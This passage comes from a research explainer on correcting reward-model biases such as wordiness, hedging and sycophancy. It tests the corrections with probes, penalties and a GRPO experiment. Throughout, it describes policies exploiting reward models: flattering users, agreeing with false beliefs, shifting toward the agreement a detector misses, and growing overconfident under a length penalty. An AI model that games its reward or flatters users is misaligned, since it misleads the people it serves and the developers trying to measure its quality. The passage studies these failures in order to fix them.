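A token penalty treats every word alike. Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's own representation of wordiness. They average its final activations over wordy correct answers, do the same for concise correct answers to the same questions, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. For each new answer, they replace the activations h with

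h − (p · h) p

which leaves nothing along that direction. If the last layer computes the score as w · h, this subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score. The first factor measures how wordy the answer looks to the reward model, and the second is the number of points the model gives for each unit of wordiness. The second factor is negative in a model that penalises wordiness, so the same procedure works in both directions. It reduced DeBERTa's preference for wordy answers and the newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

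Fein and colleagues did the same for hedging, using pairs that differed only in whether they included the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". After the correction, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions it had originally ranked correctly, and hedged answers on questions it had got wrong. The reward models therefore seem to have contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had hidden. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly. The method is less suited to sycophancy, which doesn't lie close to a single direction.

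### A penalty on agreement that is just large enough

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty to add to the training objective. It applies only when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and its size for a prompt x is

λ(x) = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. Training without the penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. A penalty of λ divides those odds by exp(λ/β), and the formula gives the λ at which the two effects cancel. If training would reduce agreement without a penalty, λ is zero.

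The optimal policy under this penalty agrees with the false belief no more often than the reference policy does. Among policies that meet this condition, it has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would have produced without the penalty. It changes only the total probabilities of agreeing and correcting answers, and keeps the relative probabilities of answers within each group.

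When agreement earns a fixed bonus of δ, the penalty needed to cancel it is also δ. If the bonus varies between answers, the penalty needed depends on how strong the optimisation is. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in the other 10%. Correcting answers score higher on average, and no penalty is needed at β = 2. As optimisation gets stronger, the required penalty rises to 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 0.5. A developer who set the penalty from the average scores would therefore set it too low for strong optimisation.

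Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This holds agreement down on average, though it may still rise on some prompts. Both versions need a way to recognise false beliefs and an agreement detector, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, the detector misses a tenth of those, and agreement earns a bonus of 0.2. With β at 0.05, training without a penalty would raise agreement to 98%. A penalty of 0.2 would lower that only to 86%, because the policy shifts to the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

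Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a trained model. The closest evidence comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a probe to estimate how sycophantic an answer was and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the answer's score. They tested this on feedback about 300 poems, using best-of-N selection up to N = 32. With one reward model, sycophancy increased with N when the scores were uncorrected but decreased with N when they were corrected. With another, sycophancy already decreased with N, and the correction made it decrease further. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the selected feedback in other respects.

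### Changing the judge itself

Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble reduces errors that differ between the models but leaves any bias they share, just as pooling raters does. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that an independent language model rated the answers selected by ensembles significantly higher than those selected by single reward models, but the ensembles still favoured longer summaries.

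Another option is to retrain the reward model on comparisons in which longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two tests of this. In the first, by Singhal and colleagues (2024), the policy improved on one dataset and got worse on another. On a third, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. In the second, by Bu and colleagues (2025), the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. It lost 45% of its comparisons with an uncorrected policy and won 25%. The reward model had probably learned from the balanced data to ignore length even where the question called for a long answer. When Bu and colleagues then let the credit for length vary with the prompt, the policy won 37% of its comparisons and lost 28%, with answers somewhat shorter than the uncorrected policy's.

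A developer can also collect new comparisons from the policy as it trains, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues attribute most overoptimisation to the policy's outputs no longer resembling the reward model's training data, which this retraining addresses. But retraining can't correct a bias that the raters have, and it can even add a new one. Hahm and colleagues found that comparisons between their policy's own answers taught a reward model to favour a word that the rater disliked.

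Developers also learn more from ordinary comparisons if they collect them before a habit is nearly universal. A comparison can show whether raters like a feature only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. For two answers drawn at random, the probability of this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers with the feature. If half of the answers contain a compliment, 50% of pairs can show whether raters like compliments, but if 99% do, only 2% of pairs can. Adding answers from the reference policy, or answers edited to remove the habit, would provide more pairs that differ.

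### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Most of the tests above measured the targeted bias or overall quality. The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* also tracked features that the correction didn't target. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

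They then tested the policies on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model gave a short factual answer and stated the probability that it was right. The discrimination row shows how well these stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
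| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At a penalty of 4, no change in confidence or accuracy was clearly larger than chance would produce. At a penalty of 8, confidence rose significantly, and TriviaQA accuracy and discrimination fell significantly. Training without a penalty changed none of these three, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

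The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That would explain why the policy sounded more confident, but not why its answers became less accurate. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or count how often the policies declined to answer.

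The penalty of 8 was also stronger than needed to correct the length bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and a penalty of 4 more than reversed that. The clear harm appeared when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were originally. The four policies trained with the penalty of 8 also differed considerably, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for their TriviaQA accuracy. All twelve runs used the same small policy, reward model and set of prompts, and single answers of at most 256 tokens. The penalty was fixed in each run rather than fitted to the measured bias.

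### Why the pressure moves

Correcting one bias can make another feature more common even though the judge's bonus for that feature stays the same. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are hedged and half are confident. Hedging adds words, so 80% of the hedged answers are long, compared with 20% of the confident ones. The judge adds 0.2 points for length and 0.1 for confidence, and β is 0.05. The reweighting formula gives these results.

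| Points for a long answer | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (no correction) | 95% | 66% |
| 0 (exact correction) | 27% | 88% |
| −0.2 (overcorrection) | 1% | 97% |

Hedged answers tend to be longer, so the bonus for length had been offsetting the disadvantage they face from the bonus for confidence. Even an exact correction of the length bias removes that offset, and an overcorrection also penalises hedged answers for their length.

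The features that change under a length penalty depend on which ones correlate with length in the policy's answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. However, the models' separate one-word verdicts showed no reliable link with length, and the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO experiment.

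The agreement penalty can shift other features in the same way, because it changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers. If it reduced the share of agreeing answers by 30 percentage points, and those answers were 125 characters shorter than correcting ones, the average answer would grow by about 37 characters.

Correcting one bias might have the welcome side effect of reducing another, if the two tend to rise together. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model through flattery also wrote longer responses, and that one trained to exploit it through length also flattered more.

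### The possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a fuller classification that includes the four outcomes described earlier, from success to overcorrection, as well as corrections that leave true reward unchanged.

| Change in true reward | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | One bias replaces another |
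| Falls | Overcorrection | One bias replaces another, with harm |

If TriviaQA accuracy is the true reward, the penalty of 8 belongs in the bottom right cell. The cell can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. For example, a length correction fitted to human labels may belong in a different cell from one fitted to a language model's labels.

If correcting a bias lowers true reward, the developer can apply only part of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If any partial correction improves on the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something of real value. The researchers did not run this test on the published corrections they examined.

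### Two published corrections under best-of-64

One study retested Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' probe on the five reward models that Fein's team had studied. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the study selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, with and without the correction.

Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, where the correlation can be different. Suppose requests for essays receive long answers with high scores, and simple questions receive short answers with low scores. The difference between the prompts then appears in the fitted curve as a bonus for length, and subtracting it penalises the longer of two essays even if the reward model gave them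 equal scores.

The table shows the average correlation within prompts, followed by the length-adjusted win rate of the answers chosen after each correction against those chosen before it. A win rate above 50% is an improvement.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After probe | After calibration | Win rate, probe | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
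| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The probe moved the correlation between length and reward towards zero in all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them.

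Neither correlation reliably predicts quality, though. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's selections improved even though it had the strongest bias after calibration, while AllenAI-Llama-8B's got worse even though the probe nearly eliminated its bias. The differences in win rate are also small, and part of them may reflect length because the adjustment for it is imperfect.

On school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, the probe raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other reward models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and had little effect on the rest. Three of the researchers who developed the probe also worked on this comparison. The comparison used the calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, as its developers had done, so a tuned version might do better.

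### What 30 published corrections measured

The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections, including these two. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for the calibration and the probe comes only from the new test. For another twelve, the papers reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The papers on the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the papers measured how confident the resulting policies sounded, although a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.

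Correcting a known bias can still improve a policy overall. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a small extra model to capture the length bias and discarded it before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to an uncorrected one about 57% of the time, and its answers were shorter. If the policy also became more confident, the judges still preferred it overall, though people can miss errors in confident answers.

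### Corrections for agents

The theory behind these results treats each output as a single answer, but in a long task, errors in a correction add up just as errors in a score do. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 points for every search, and a developer who overestimates the bonus deducts 0.03. This leaves a penalty of only 0.01 per search, but over 50 searches it comes to 0.5 points, half of what the agent earned for finishing in the earlier example. The agent would have a reason to skip searches it needs.

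Experiments with agents have tested simpler changes. Verma and colleagues made the default mark stricter, and Modecrua and colleagues removed credit for lookups. But correcting a judge doesn't by itself undo what an agent has already learned. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the tool-calling habit continued after the bonus that created it had ended.

Optimisation pressure can also move to a feature that nobody is checking. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the hidden nationality signal in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment as an example. Changing one fact and leaving the rest alone exposed that signal. A developer could use the same test to check a correction for tool calls, by giving the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a search is necessary and seeing whether it still searches when it should.
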